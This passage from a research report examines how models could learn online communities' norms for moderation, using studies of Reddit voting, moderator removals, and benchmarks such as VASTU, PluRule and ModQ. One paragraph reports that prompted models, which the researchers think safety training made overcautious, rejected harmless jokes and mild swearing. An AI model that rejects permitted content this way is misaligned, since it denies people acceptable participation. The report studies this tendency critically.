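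Ordinary members helped by downvoting these comments until Reddit hid them. One woman, who never wrote comments herself, said that if everyone did this, "It will be like it never happened." Others reported the comments for moderators to remove. A reminder of the rules appeared in the empty comment box. Because none of this leaves text that a model could read, a model trained on the surviving threads could learn that commenters discuss the stories as real events, but it would have little evidence that praise is forbidden.

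The interviewees mostly thought the system worked, but only one had left the forum, so Kiene and colleagues may have missed people who disliked it. One interviewee noticed that people there rarely share their own experiences. This fits Chandrasekharan and colleagues' finding that moderators of r/nosleep and three similar subreddits seem to remove personal anecdotes.

In *Preventing Harassment and Increasing Group Participation Through Social Norms*, Matias (2019) posted the rules in randomly chosen discussions in a science forum with 13 million subscribers, and newcomers to those discussions followed the rules more often. Such announcements state a norm explicitly, but corpus builders may discard them along with other posts by bots and moderators. Prominent guidelines may also suggest to readers that people often break them, according to the course notes *Regulation and Prosocial Norms*,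 which summarise design advice by Kraut and Resnick.

### Why members often stay silent

A reply such as "We don't post jokes here" identifies both the behaviour and the norm, so it is about the best evidence of disapproval a thread can contain. But most people who disapprove of a comment never write such a reply. Objecting takes time and can start an argument, while everyone benefits from a better-behaved forum, including those who stay silent.

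The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in 1986. His 20 players could cheat to gain 3 points, which made each of the others lose 1 point. Anyone who noticed could punish the cheat, who lost 9 points, but the punisher lost 2. Since players were never better off for punishing, they tended to stop, and cheating spread. Axelrod then added a metanorm, a norm that people should punish those who fail to punish. A player who noticed a cheat and did nothing could now lose 9 points too. Losing 2 points to punish a cheat is worthwhile if the chance of losing 9 for doing nothing is above 2/9, or about 22%. With the metanorm, cheating stayed rare in all five of his runs.

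The simulation illustrates the incentives but doesn't prove that metanorms work. Galán and Izquierdo rebuilt it in 2005 and found that, even with the metanorm, cheating could take over if they ran the simulation longer or changed its settings slightly.

On Reddit, hardly anyone criticizes a member for ignoring an insult. Members therefore have little reason to object beyond their own annoyance, so a model should not count their silence as approval.

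The sociologist Christine Horne argues in *The Rewards of Punishment* (2009) that people punish violations mainly when they expect support from others whose good opinion matters to them. If so, regulars in a close-knit forum should object more readily than strangers in a huge one, even if both dislike the behaviour equally. A model that counted objections would then wrongly rate the close-knit forum's norm as stronger. It could also underrate that norm, because members of cohesive groups are more likely to follow norms spontaneously, according to the course notes *Norms & breaching*, and this leaves fewer violations to object to. The notes also recommend correcting people in ways that save face, and when moderators do that in private messages, the correction doesn't appear in the thread.

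### Objections from people who don't mean them

Some people enforce norms they privately reject. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy showed this in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (2009), with experiments on wine tasting and the evaluation of an academic text. Participants who had gone along with a group's opinion under social pressure then publicly criticised the one person who disagreed with it. The researchers argue that people do this to make their conformity look sincere. In a third experiment, observers took such criticism as a sign of genuine support for the norm.

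A model would probably make the same inference as those observers. False enforcement can also keep pluralistic ignorance going. If members don't mind jokes but believe others do, a few may tell jokers off to look like good members. Other members read this as further evidence that jokes are unwelcome, and the thread fills with objections that look sincere.

It's unclear how common false enforcement is on Reddit. Participants in the experiments faced a small group directly, whereas most Reddit users write under pseudonyms and can easily leave. False enforcement seems more likely among regulars who care about their reputation.

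Members can also be mistaken about a norm. According to New Public's research roundup, *Understanding how norms shape digital spaces*, seeing violations go unpunished can mislead members about what their group accepts. If moderators leave up most insults, some members may stop objecting because they assume insults are allowed.

### When members are harsher than moderators

Objections can also overstate what moderators want. *A Minute from the Moderators* (February 2026), from the Fediverse server Hachyderm, describes one case. The Fediverse is a network of independently run social media sites whose users can talk to each other. Before 2022, its fairly small communities had developed norms, many of them unwritten, about content warnings, hashtags and written descriptions of images. Then large numbers of people arrived from Twitter without knowing these norms.

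Many established members yelled at newcomers for leaving out content warnings instead of asking them to add one. The moderators understand the frustration but think the yelling failed, because people still don't use content warnings consistently. They think newcomers learned to expect abuse and ignore it, and so missed the request for warnings too. The moderators ask members to say what they want, for example by replying "please credit me when you share" to someone who jokes about stealing a post.

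This is one team's impression, without any counts, and a few very angry members may have stood out. The moderators object to how members enforce the norms, not to the norms themselves. But a model that learned from the replies could easily treat anger as a sign of a serious violation. If it ranked violations by the hostility of the replies, it might rate a missing content warning as worse than an insult that everyone ignored. It might also flag the angry replies, which the moderators would probably consider the bigger problem.

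The moderators add that people hold queer and Black members to stricter standards and report them for things they let others do. A model trained on such objections could learn to rate the same comment as worse when these members write it, especially if the model can detect their dialect or has data on who wrote each comment.

The people who write replies may not be typical members either. Kellogg Insight's *trolls poison political discussions for everyone else* describes research by Mamakos and Finkel, who found that contentious people are overrepresented in political discussions on Reddit because they drive out more agreeable people. A model trained on those threads would learn disproportionately from contentious members.

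### What happens after a violation

Objections are useful only if some conversation follows the violation and survives. In *Conversational Resilience*, Lambert, Rajagopal and Chandrasekharan (2022) measured how often conversations continue after a comment that moderators later removed. They used 11.5 million comments from eight subreddits, posted between May 2016 and February 2017, and split the threads into branches, each running from a top-level comment through the replies to a single final comment.

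Moderators had removed at least one comment in 239,348 branches. In 53% of these, someone posted another comment after the first removed one. Of the branches that continued, 64% contained another removed comment. Some of the later removals probably come from moderators clearing everything below a bad comment rather than from new violations.

Only about 19% of the branches therefore had a continuation that moderators left completely intact. The share was 53% in r/nba but just 9% in r/Games, where moderators removed a much larger share of comments. A model may therefore have the least to learn from in the most strictly moderated forums, which are also the most likely to have unusual norms. The other branches may still contain useful replies, since moderators didn't necessarily remove everything after the first removed comment. Busy arguments also count more than once, because one removed comment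 can belong to several branches.

Conversations were less likely to continue after highly toxic comments and after comments that many of Chandrasekharan and colleagues' classifiers flagged, perhaps because moderators removed those comments before many people saw them. The surviving discussion may therefore underrepresent members' reactions to the worst violations.

Lambert and colleagues didn't record whether the later comments objected to the violation, joined in or changed the subject. They looked for "prosocial" comments, such as polite or supportive ones, and found them in only 5.5% of the branches that continued. They checked 100 of these comments by hand and agreed with the label on 69. Their method counts any expression of gratitude as prosocial, but they mention that r/science moderators would remove a comment like "Thank you!". So a friendly comment may be a violation, and a model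 can't find this norm by looking for hostility.

### Votes as a measure of approval

Votes avoid some of these problems. Voting takes one click. Other members can't see who voted, so a downvote doesn't invite retaliation and can't be used to show off loyalty to a norm. Scores also come with the threads, so nobody has to annotate the threads by hand.

But members may upvote a comment because it is funny or because they agree with it, even if they think it breaks a norm. The score also depends on how many people saw the comment. An early reply to a popular post can collect thousands of votes, while an equally good one posted a day later gets three. And Reddit's score is upvotes minus downvotes, so a comment that 500 people upvote and 500 downvote has the same score as one that nobody voted on.

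To handle these problems, some researchers try to isolate one feature of a comment, such as its formality, and others train models to predict scores from the whole comment.

### Plotting approval against behaviour

In the 1960s, the social scientist Jay Jackson proposed the Return Potential Model, which represents a norm as a curve showing how much a group approves or disapproves of different amounts of a behaviour. The curve peaks at the ideal amount. For talking in a seminar, approval might rise from silence to a few remarks and then fall as someone starts to dominate. A curve suits such behaviour better than a list of forbidden acts, because an act that is welcome in moderation can become annoying in excess.

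Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VALUESCOPE*, estimated these curves for 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance, using comments from 2019 to 2023. They studied politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and length. For formality, the method works like this:

1. GPT-4 compares pairs of comments and picks the more formal one. A smaller model learns from these choices to score the formality of any comment.
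2. Llama 3 8B, another language model, rewrites real comments in five versions from very casual to very formal, keeping the content the same.
3. A separate model for each subreddit predicts the score of each version from its text, the title of the post and the time.
4. The researchers compare each rewrite with the original, then average the changes in predicted score at each level of formality to draw the curve.

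They illustrate this by rewriting "ty!" as "thank you". Suppose the change raises the comment's formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and its predicted score from 2 to 5. Both versions express the same gratitude under the same post, so the method attributes the 3 extra points to the extra formality.

In the politics subreddits, approval was nearly the same for formal and neutral comments but fell steeply as comments became more casual. This looks more like a norm against casual comments than one favouring formal ones. In the science subreddits, approval rose as comments went from toxic to supportive, and it rose more in r/askscience than in its parody, r/shittyaskscience.

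These results are plausible, but nobody voted on the rewritten comments. When the models had to pick the higher-scoring of two real comments, they were right 73.9% of the time, and they may do worse on artificial text. People who knew the subreddits judged 71% of the rewrites suitable for posting, compared with 91% of the originals. If a rewrite sounds wrong for other reasons, the drop in score may appear on the curve as an effect of formality.

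The method also finds only norms on the scales that researchers choose in advance. Someone studying politeness and humour would not discover that r/AskReddit dislikes links to Wikipedia. A community that likes warm comments in general may also reject some of them. Members of r/askscience seem to like supportive comments, but moderators there seem to remove bare thank-yous, so a model that relies on the curve for r/askscience could wrongly treat bare thank-yous as welcome.

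### Predicting which comments members like

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise comments that a particular community values. Its 75,000 comments date from May 2016 to February 2017 and come from 15 subreddits about games, science, questions and answers, advice and politics. Half scored in the top 5% of their subreddit, and the other half came from below the 70th percentile (an appendix instead describes this half as the bottom 30%). Leaving out the comments in between makes the task easier than ranking a whole thread.

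The researchers tested several kinds of model. They fine-tuned encoders, which turn text into embeddings, on the scores, either for all 15 subreddits together or for each one separately. They also fine-tuned two small language models and prompted larger ones with a description of the task, without training them on it.

| Model | Fine-tuned on these subreddits? | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detoxify, a toxicity detector, with less toxic comments ranked higher | No | 0.45 |
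| GPT-5-mini, best prompt | No | 0.57 |
| DialogRPT, trained earlier on scores from across Reddit | No | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o, with a description of the subreddit and the parent comment | No | 0.62 |
| Gemma-3-4B, with the same context | Yes | 0.71 |
| BERT, one model per subreddit | Yes | 0.71 |
| ModernBERT, one model for all subreddits | Yes | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, one model per subreddit | Yes | 0.74 |

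Detoxify rated the high-scoring comment as less toxic in only 45% of pairs, so removing toxic comments and finding valued ones are different tasks. Similarly, Rajadesingan and colleagues found almost no correlation between toxicity and score in political subreddits (r = 0.028).

This is consistent with the science curves, in which toxicity lowered the predicted score, because those curves compare versions of the same comment, whereas the Detoxify analysis compared different comments. A rude joke may score well because it is funny, even if a politer version would have scored better. A model trained on raw scores could therefore learn that rudeness is harmless when members only tolerate it because they like the joke.

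Goyal and colleagues conclude that models need training on each community because prompting is not enough. Their evidence supports this for the models they tested, but the gap between GPT-4o and ModernBERT exaggerates the benefit of training. ModernBERT gave each comment a graded score, while the language models answered only "high" or "low". Two comments with the same answer are tied, and a tie counts as half a correct pair, so a model loses credit for finer distinctions it could have made. Gemma-3-4B also answered only "high" or "low", so its lead of 0.09 over GPT-4o is the fairer measure of what training adds.

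With a basic prompt, the general models missed over 80% of the high-scoring comments. The researchers think that safety training makes models reject casual or edgy comments. When they read 150 of GPT-4o's errors, they found that it often rejected short jokes and harmless swearing, and sometimes overrated authoritative-sounding but wrong answers in expert forums. But the basic prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5% of its subreddit. A model that took this literally would rarely answer yes, even though half of the test comments were in the top 5%.

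The prompted models are also old now, and stronger ones may do better. But there is some more recent evidence of the same weakness. Goyal and colleagues cite CommunityBench, a 2026 benchmark on which Lin and Wei found that models systematically struggle with the preferences of particular communities.

Training a separate ModernBERT for each subreddit raised AUROC by just 0.01 over a single shared model. But each separate model learned from about 4,000 comments and the shared one from about 60,000, so the local examples must have been much more useful per comment. The small gain therefore doesn't necessarily mean that communities mostly like the same things. An analysis of simpler models also found clear differences between communities. Polite, supportive and agreeable language predicted high scores in advice forums but slightly lower ones in gaming forums.

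Context also helped. Adding a description of the subreddit raised Gemma-3-4B's AUROC only from 0.65 to 0.66, but adding the parent comment raised it to 0.71. In Tran and colleagues' tests on r/changemyview, earlier comments made little difference to predicting rudeness. Approval may depend more on the conversation than rudeness does, since whether a reply is witty depends on what it responds to. This modestly supports pretraining on whole threads instead of isolated comments.

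### Where votes and removals could disagree

For moderation, the most informative comments are those that members like and moderators remove, such as a popular joke in r/science. VASTU excludes all removed comments, so it can't be used to measure how often members' votes conflict with moderators' decisions, or to test whether a model trained on votes would approve comments that moderators remove. It also excludes comments of five or fewer tokens (words or other short pieces of text), such as a bare "thank you".

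Because removed comments are missing, the link between toxicity and low scores also looks weaker than it is. Moderators may already have removed many of the insults that members would have downvoted most heavily, leaving mostly the ones that members tolerated.

*Follow the Rules (or Not)* gives some idea of what votes leave out. Coders looked for reasons behind high and low comment scores in subreddits about recovery from opioid use. High-scoring comments tended to be encouraging, describe personal experience and use local slang such as "subs" for Suboxone, a medication for opioid addiction. Low-scoring ones were often discouraging or very short, or advised people to quit suddenly without medication.

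The researchers also sorted the subreddits' written rules about giving support into six categories. They inferred norms in three of these from the votes: don't prescribe specific treatments, don't reinforce stigma, and stay relevant to what the person asked. They did not find norms in the other three categories, which prohibit asking for personal details, arranging sales of drugs or other products, and self-promotion. Moderators may have removed most comments that broke these rules, or the 100 comments that the coders compared may have been too few to include any.

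Judging by the votes, members also seemed to value commenters who identified themselves as clinicians or as people with relevant experience. This norm appeared in neither the rules nor the earlier research the team reviewed. Researchers hope to find unwritten norms like this, but the evidence for this one is thin. The coders knew which comment had scored higher when they looked for reasons, and people can usually think of a reason after the fact. A stronger test would use the inferred norms to predict the scores of comments the coders hadn't seen.

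To compare votes with removals directly, researchers would have to record each comment's score repeatedly until moderators removed it. A copy made within seconds of posting contains the text but almost no votes, and by the next day the text is gone. Researchers would also have to compare comments of the same age. If moderators removed a joke after ten minutes, when it had 12 points, researchers would need to compare that score with the scores of surviving comments in the same subreddit after ten minutes, because final scores include many more hours of votes.

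## Adding written rules and past decisions

Moderators can often supply the community's written rules and a record of how they handled earlier comments, neither of which unlabelled threads include. The rules are easy to add, since many subreddits already publish them. A record of decisions takes time to build up, but it can show what moderators mean by a vague rule such as "be civil".

### What communities write down

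Subreddits' rules depend on the community but also have a lot in common across the site, as Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018) found in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, a study of 100,000 subreddits.

Written rules have become more common on Reddit since its early years. Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, tracked the rules of 2,281 subreddits from 2011 to 2023 using pages saved in the Internet Archive. Of the subreddits whose rules were first archived in 2011–2013, between 37% and 51% had very few rules, depending on the year. Later subreddits increasingly started with a ready-made set of rules about civility, or about topic and format. Existing subreddits also tended to add rules, with 1,160 month-to-month moves towards heavier regulation and 796 towards lighter. The researchers call this drift "irreversible",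 which seems too strong when two in five moves were towards lighter regulation.

Rules about enforcement changed most often relative to how common they were, and rules about harassment and staying on topic changed least. Some of these changes may be labelling errors, because a language model sorted the rules into types and its labels matched the majority of three human coders only 67% of the time. But rules do change, so a builder who pairs old comments with today's rules will sometimes use a rule that didn't exist when the moderators made their decision.

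Subreddits on similar topics often adopt the same rules, and moderators who run several subreddits carry some rules from one to another. But other things being equal, subreddits with many members in common were less likely to adopt each other's rules of several types, and were not significantly more likely to do so for any type. Hebert and colleagues' pretraining experiment grouped subreddits by shared membership. If such subreddits tend to choose different rules, a model that learns to treat them as one community may learn to ignore differences that their moderators care about.

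Communities also write rules for reasons other than controlling behaviour. Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, interviewed 40 leaders of subreddits, fan wikis and Fediverse servers. Leaders had adopted some rules to solve a problem and others to make their community look legitimate or to set it apart from similar ones. Whether they changed a rule depended partly on how much time the volunteers had. So moderators may rarely enforce a published rule, and a rule may be missing only because nobody got round to writing it. The researchers recruited from groups of communities with similar rules, which may have made copying rules between communities look more common than it is.

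### How moderators bend their own rules

Even a complete, current list of rules doesn't settle every decision. Abonizio, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Intelligence Online*, studied 13 communities on Reddit, Discord, Slack, Mastodon and Bluesky. They spent two to four hours with each of 26 moderators and 13 members, watched moderators' private chats, and asked moderators to talk through specific decisions.

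All 13 communities had what the researchers call "release valves", times or places where moderators relaxed the written rules. One subreddit banned self-promotion but allowed it on "Promo Friday". A Discord server about UFOs banned spam and personal attacks, but members sometimes called each other names for hours in its "conflict-resolution" channel. Moderators still removed racist slurs and bullying there, although the channel had no written rule distinguishing these from the name-calling they allowed.

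A model given only the rule against self-promotion would flag the promotional posts allowed on Fridays. Builders could fix that by adding the exception to the rule. Other decisions depended on facts that no rule could include. In one popular subreddit, a long-standing member wrote "snitches get stitches" in a heated thread. A senior moderator didn't think the member meant to start violence, but removed the comment because the phrase had set off fights before. In a subreddit about gender and identity, someone's long personal story included the words "I'm a real woman", which could be a statement of identity or a jab at trans women. The moderator checked the author's history, saw they were active in anti-trans forums, and removed the comment and the author.

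A record of earlier decisions might have helped a model with the first comment. It would have needed the author's history to judge the second, but that history could also lead it to penalise people for where else they post. Sometimes there may be no single answer to learn. Abonizio and colleagues saw two moderators reach different conclusions from the same evidence, depending on their standing in the community.

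The study was a joint project of a consultancy and Jigsaw, a Google unit that was developing a moderation tool. It covered 13 communities chosen for their variety, so it can't show how often moderators depart from their rules. But it is a good reason to expect a model working from the rules alone to disagree with moderators fairly often.

### Choosing the broken rule

Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *PluRule*, measured how well models apply written rules. They built a test from 13,371 violations in 1,989 subreddits, in four steps:

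1. They collected about 9 million comments by human moderators from an archive of Reddit.
2. They compared the embedding of each comment with those of the subreddit's rules, and kept the comments that closely matched exactly one rule.
3. They took the comment that the moderator had replied to as the violation. They paired it with a comment under the same post, at a similar depth in the thread, that had no reply from a moderator.
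4. A language model checked that the moderator was saying someone had broken the rule and not just discussing it.

Three of the researchers then worked out the right rule for 100 of the moderators' comments by hand, and the automatic label was correct for 96.

The test gives a model one comment at a time, with the subreddit's description and all its rules. The model must pick the rule that the comment broke or answer "No rules broken". Half of the comments are acceptable, so always answering "No rules broken" scores 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% from the comment alone and 57.7% when also given the thread, the original post and information on which comments had the same author. Three smaller open models scored about 50% or less.

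The 50% comparison makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was, because a program that never flags anything is useless to moderators. GPT-5.2 named the right rule for 43% of the violations. But it also wrongly flagged 28% of the acceptable comments, which would overwhelm the moderators of a busy forum. That rate would probably be lower in ordinary use, since the test takes its acceptable comments from discussions where someone had just broken a rule. Some of those comments may also be violations that moderators missed. Newer models may do better.

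Scores varied with the type of rule. GPT-5.2 correctly judged 69% of comments in pairs involving civility rules and 63% for self-promotion, but only 44% for relevance and 43% for low effort. Kachwala and colleagues conclude that models can enforce norms that most communities share but struggle with local ones.

The civility result is solid, but the low scores are much less certain. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) used the same test and counted only 21 pairs about low-effort rules. Those pairs contain 42 comments, which gives a margin of error of about ±15 percentage points, so GPT-5.2's true accuracy on such rules could be above 50%. Across all rule types, accuracy was only weakly related to how many subreddits had that type of rule, and the relationship was statistically significant for only one model.

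### The "paid shill" comment

One of GPT-5.2's errors shows what an exact match with the moderator requires. In December 2020, members of r/santamonica were discussing a lawsuit over a hotel's redevelopment. One argued that hotels bring in customers and taxes. Another replied, "You must work for Dell", accused Dell of avoiding taxes on the hotel, and called him a "right wing a-hole".

Two of the subreddit's seven rules seem relevant. One requires members to respect other redditors and disagree without personal attacks. The other forbids calling people paid shills just because they disagree. The correct answer in the test is the rule about shills, because the commenter had no evidence that the other member worked for Dell. GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respect and gave the "right wing a-hole" remark as its reason.

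That reason is poor because the insult was aimed at Dell, while the rule protects other members of the subreddit. But the answer is defensible, since falsely accusing someone of being paid for their opinion is also disrespectful. The test accepts only one rule for each comment, so this answer counts as a complete failure, even though a moderator who saw GPT-5.2's flag would probably have acted on the comment.

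To answer correctly, a model has to infer that the moderators would cite their separate rule for this kind of accusation rather than the general one. It could infer this from the list of rules, but an earlier case in which they cited the shill rule for a similar remark would make it much easier.

### Violations that moderators explained

PluRule includes a violation only if a moderator replied to it publicly with wording close to a rule's text. Moderators often remove the worst comments without replying, so Kachwala and colleagues expect the violations in PluRule to be milder than average. Communities whose moderators rarely reply are also underrepresented. The researchers excluded comments whose text was missing from the archive, and moderator accounts whose names suggested a bot. If a bot removes every comment that only says "thank you" from a subreddit without replying, PluRule will contain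 none of those comments.

Silent removal is common enough that Reddit has started to address it. According to the copy of Reddit's changelog in Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), in October 2026 it began testing automatic notices to authors whose posts moderators had removed without giving a reason, though the notices don't give the reason either.

The rules in PluRule date from November 2025, while the comments are from 2023 or earlier. A moderator's words had to match a current rule closely, which should exclude most rules that have since disappeared. But the list of options may include rules the moderator couldn't have cited at the time. Like NormVio, PluRule can't include norms that moderators enforce without a written rule.

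### Showing the model precedents

A precedent is an earlier comment together with the moderators' decision on it. Courts use precedents to treat similar cases the same way, and the hard part is deciding which features make two cases similar.

Mazzoni and Failla gave precedents to two models, Jev and Laya. Both read ordinary text, as a chatbot does, but they choose from a list and give a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. For each comment in PluRule, Mazzoni and Failla found the five most similar comments with known outcomes from the same subreddit, and showed the model those comments and the decisions on them.

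Precedents can raise scores trivially by narrowing the options. Suppose a subreddit has ten rules, and the five precedents involve only two of them. A model that can choose only those two or "No rules broken" has three options instead of 11, so it will do better even by guessing. On the full test set, Jev scored 58.3% when it could choose only from the rules in its precedents, but it named the right rule for just 27% of violations, and in many cases the right rule wasn't among the options.

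In the main comparison, the model could therefore always choose from all of the subreddit's rules. The table shows results for the full test set and for the six largest communities in PluRule, including r/changemyview and r/excel.

| Model and comments | Precedents | Exactly right | Violations with the right rule | Acceptable comments cleared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jev, six largest communities | No | 52.7% | 37.1% | 68.3% |
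| Jev, six largest communities | Yes | 65.1% | 62.3% | 67.8% |
| Jev, full test set | No | 48.4% | 35.3% | 61.4% |
| Jev, full test set | Yes | 53.6% | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Laya, six largest communities | No | 38.1% | 1.6% | 74.5% |
| Laya, six largest communities | Yes | 36.7% | 5.4% | 67.9% |
| Laya, full test set | No | 35.8% | 3.9% | 67.7% |
| Laya, full test set | Yes | 37.1% | 6.3% | 67.9% |

In the six largest communities, precedents raised Jev's exact accuracy by 12.35 points. That is more than four times what GPT-5.2 gained from seeing the thread, though the two models were tested under different conditions. All of Jev's gain came from violations, and it cleared acceptable comments about as often as before.

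About half of the gain came from citing the same rules as the moderators. When any flag on a violation was counted as correct, whichever rule the model named, Jev's accuracy rose by only 6.7 points, from 64.4% to 71.1%. In Park and colleagues' work on NormVio, adding the subreddit's name similarly helped a model label insults as the local moderators did. Citing the right rule helps moderators explain a removal, but it doesn't help them find violations.

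Laya hardly benefited, so precedents don't help every model. With or without them, it almost never named the right rule.

Mazzoni and Failla also tested the models on sentences that other researchers had labelled under Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies. Precedents raised Jev's exact accuracy on these sentences by 22 points. In another version of the test, they gave Jev precedents without written descriptions of the policies. It scored 50.9% when the precedents carried the policies' names and 52.5% when arbitrary codes replaced the names, so five examples were evidently enough for Jev to infer much of what a policy covered.

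Jev's confidence also helped indicate whether its answers were right. In the six largest communities, it was at least 80% confident about 45% of comments, and four-fifths of those answers were correct. A forum could act on the confident answers automatically and leave the other comments to moderators, but one in five of the automatic decisions would be wrong.

### Communities with few precedents

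Jev gained less on the full test set, probably mainly because most subreddits in it have few or no precedents. Of PluRule's 1,989 subreddits, 1,128 have only one violation, which is in the test set, so there are no earlier decisions to show the model. These subreddits supply 40% of the test pairs.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the gain in the subreddits in between. In a version of the experiment with longer inputs, Jev gained 4.4 points on the full test set and 11.4 points on the test pairs from the six largest communities, which make up 23% of the set. If it gained nothing in subreddits without precedents, it must have gained about 5 points in the other 855 subreddits that had them. Those subreddits had fewer than five usable precedents each on average, so even a few precedents seem to help.

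If community-norm pretraining works, it would add the most in communities with no recorded decisions, since even a small subreddit may have thousands of ordinary comments. Mazzoni and Failla didn't try precedents with a model pretrained this way, so whether the two would complement each other is unknown.

The gains also varied by type of rule. In the version with longer inputs, accuracy rose by 3 points for civility rules and by 9 points for the large group of rules that fit no common type. The larger gain for unusual rules is encouraging for local norms, although Jev's input also included a precedent involving the right rule more often for these violations (63%) than for civility violations (52%). For low-effort rules, the figure was only 19%, and accuracy didn't change.

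Precedents have weaknesses that more data won't necessarily fix. The researchers chose them by how similar the comments were, not the circumstances. In a subreddit that allows adverts only on Fridays, the closest match to an advert posted on a Tuesday may be one that moderators allowed on a Friday. Precedents can also pass on old inconsistencies, such as leniency towards popular regulars.

Precedents could in principle cover unwritten norms, since a removed thank-you message is a precedent even if no rule mentions thanks. The PluRule experiments can't test this, because every violation in them matches a written rule. A fair test would need removals for which moderators gave no reason, and an extra answer option such as "removed under no written rule".

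### New rules and new communities

Moderators need a model that can apply a new rule on the day they publish it. Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026), in *Asking for It*, built two such models, called ModQ, which take the community's full list of rules as input with each comment. ModQ-Select scores how well each rule fits the comment and picks the best match. ModQ-Extract marks the passage in the list that the comment broke. During training, the researchers shuffled and renumbered the rules for ModQ-Extract and sometimes deleted one, so that it couldn't memorise each community's list.

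They trained the models on NormVio and on new data from Lemmy, an open-source alternative to Reddit that publishes a log of moderators' actions. The Lemmy data has 40,534 comments from 413 communities, of which moderators had removed 19,016. It avoids one of PluRule's problems because the log preserves the community's description from the time the moderator acted, and that description usually contains the rules. It still covers only removals with a stated reason that the researchers could match to a rule.

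To test ModQ on new communities and new rules, Samory and colleagues kept 20 communities and 20 rules out of the training data. ModQ's scores fell on both but mostly stayed above those of two earlier methods. This is useful evidence for new communities but weaker evidence for new rules, because the researchers counted the same rule in two communities as two rules. A model tested on a held-out "be civil" rule had probably trained on many others like it, especially since communities copy each other's rules. A rule against praising horror stories, like the one in r/NoSleep, would have been a harder test.

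ModQ's scores are much higher than those on PluRule, but its acceptable comments were a random sample from the same communities, which makes them easier to tell from violations than comments from the same argument would be. On Lemmy, ModQ-Select reached an average F1 of 0.87 at separating acceptable comments from violations. A simple program based only on which words a comment contains, trained separately for each community, reached 0.76.

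When ModQ-Select was wrong, it often labelled a violation as acceptable, particularly for rules about civility, content and format. This tendency means it raises fewer false alarms. It is small enough to train on a consumer graphics card, so volunteers could run it themselves.

### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit's Rules Hub brings a model that reads the rules into everyday use. It applies a rule according to its intent, so moderators no longer have to guess every wording an offender might use. Moderators can preview its behaviour before they switch it on and check logs afterwards, according to the announcement that Social Media Today quotes. Android Authority describes the tool as optional.

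Reddit has started rolling out Rules Hub in the communities that have least to lose. In August 2026, it decided to offer Rules Hub to all newly created communities, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). From September 9, Reddit extended it to communities that had never set up AutoModerator and to moderators who had recently signed up for early access. According to the changelog that Releasebot copied, an improved model could now handle some rules that Rules Hub hadn't supported. October's changelog has nothing further about it.

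New communities can benefit from a tool that needs no list of forbidden words and no past decisions. But they have little history to use in checking whether the model applies their rules correctly. A preview run on a few dozen comments won't show much about how the model handles rare violations.

Moderators of established subreddits have been less enthusiastic. Scott's *Reddit mods* quotes one who wrote that "Automod is load bearing" and that Rules Hub could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. Another asked Reddit to stop fixing things that weren't broken. Reddit's vice-president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator, but said moving to Rules Hub was still the goal. These are a few comments in a short news item, so they don't show how many moderators agree. The September update may also have raised the number of rules Rules Hub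 can enforce.

Jigsaw was more cautious with the tool that came from its own research, which scores comments against guidelines written in ordinary language. Abonizio and colleagues report that Jigsaw gave the tool to professional safety teams instead of volunteer moderators because early tests raised concerns about misuse.

The moderators' objection is reasonable even if the model improves. Many subreddits keep out spammers by automatically removing posts from accounts that are very new or have little karma. AutoModerator can check exactly whether an account is three days old, and this check doesn't require interpreting the intent of a rule.

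## Checking the inferred norms against moderators' decisions

A preview shows moderators which comments a model would flag. To check whether the model has learned the norms they enforce, moderators also have to compare its flags with their own removals. The result is easy to misread. If the model flags an insult that is still up, the model may be wrong about what moderators allow, or the moderators may never have seen the insult.

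*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) studied r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. It calls a comment "problematic" if moderators would judge that it broke a rule, whether or not they removed it. Removal records can't identify all of these comments, so someone has to ask moderators to judge the doubtful ones.

### Errors to expect

Builders should write down the errors they expect before making the comparison, because almost any error is easy to explain afterwards. The predictions below are for a model trained first on visible threads and then on a modest number of labelled removals from other subreddits. Its training data includes no removals from the subreddit where it is tested.

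| Type of norm | Expected error | Reason | What would refute the prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tolerated incivility, such as mild insults | Misses insults that moderators would remove if they saw them | Visible threads contain many insults and few objections | Moderators review unflagged comments and find hardly any insults they would remove |
| Well-enforced quality rules, such as a ban on bare thanks | Misses violations | Moderators have removed nearly all the examples, and most other subreddits allow them | The model flags most of the removed thank-yous and leaves equally rare harmless comments alone |
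| Passive norms, such as one against spoilers that nobody has posted | Misses the first violation | The threads contain neither violations nor objections | Moderators write sample violations, and the model flags them but not harmless comments on the same subject |
| Norms about who is speaking, such as who may use a slur | Flags friendly uses by members of the group | The text rarely identifies the author, so the model relies on the word | Moderators who know the author overturn flags on group members no more often than flags on outsiders |
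| Rules that need user history, such as a ban on new accounts | Misses violations | The comment doesn't show the account's age or earlier posts | Giving the model the account's history doesn't improve its results on these rules |
| Norms that protect moderators | Flags harmless mentions of moderators | Most mentions in the labelled removals are hostile | The model flags polite questions about moderators no more often than similar questions about other members |

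The prediction about user history is almost certain to hold, because the model lacks the information it needs. Rules about user history do appear in moderators' records. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) sorted the removal reasons logged by moderators of 24 subreddits in *The Gray Area*, and had to add a category for removals based on an account's age or low karma.

There is also direct evidence for the last prediction, since some of Kim and colleagues' classifiers flagged every harmless comment containing the word "mod". But the error could be small in many subreddits. Weld and colleagues found that removed comments seldom mention moderators, so a small set of labelled removals may contain too few examples for a classifier to learn the error.

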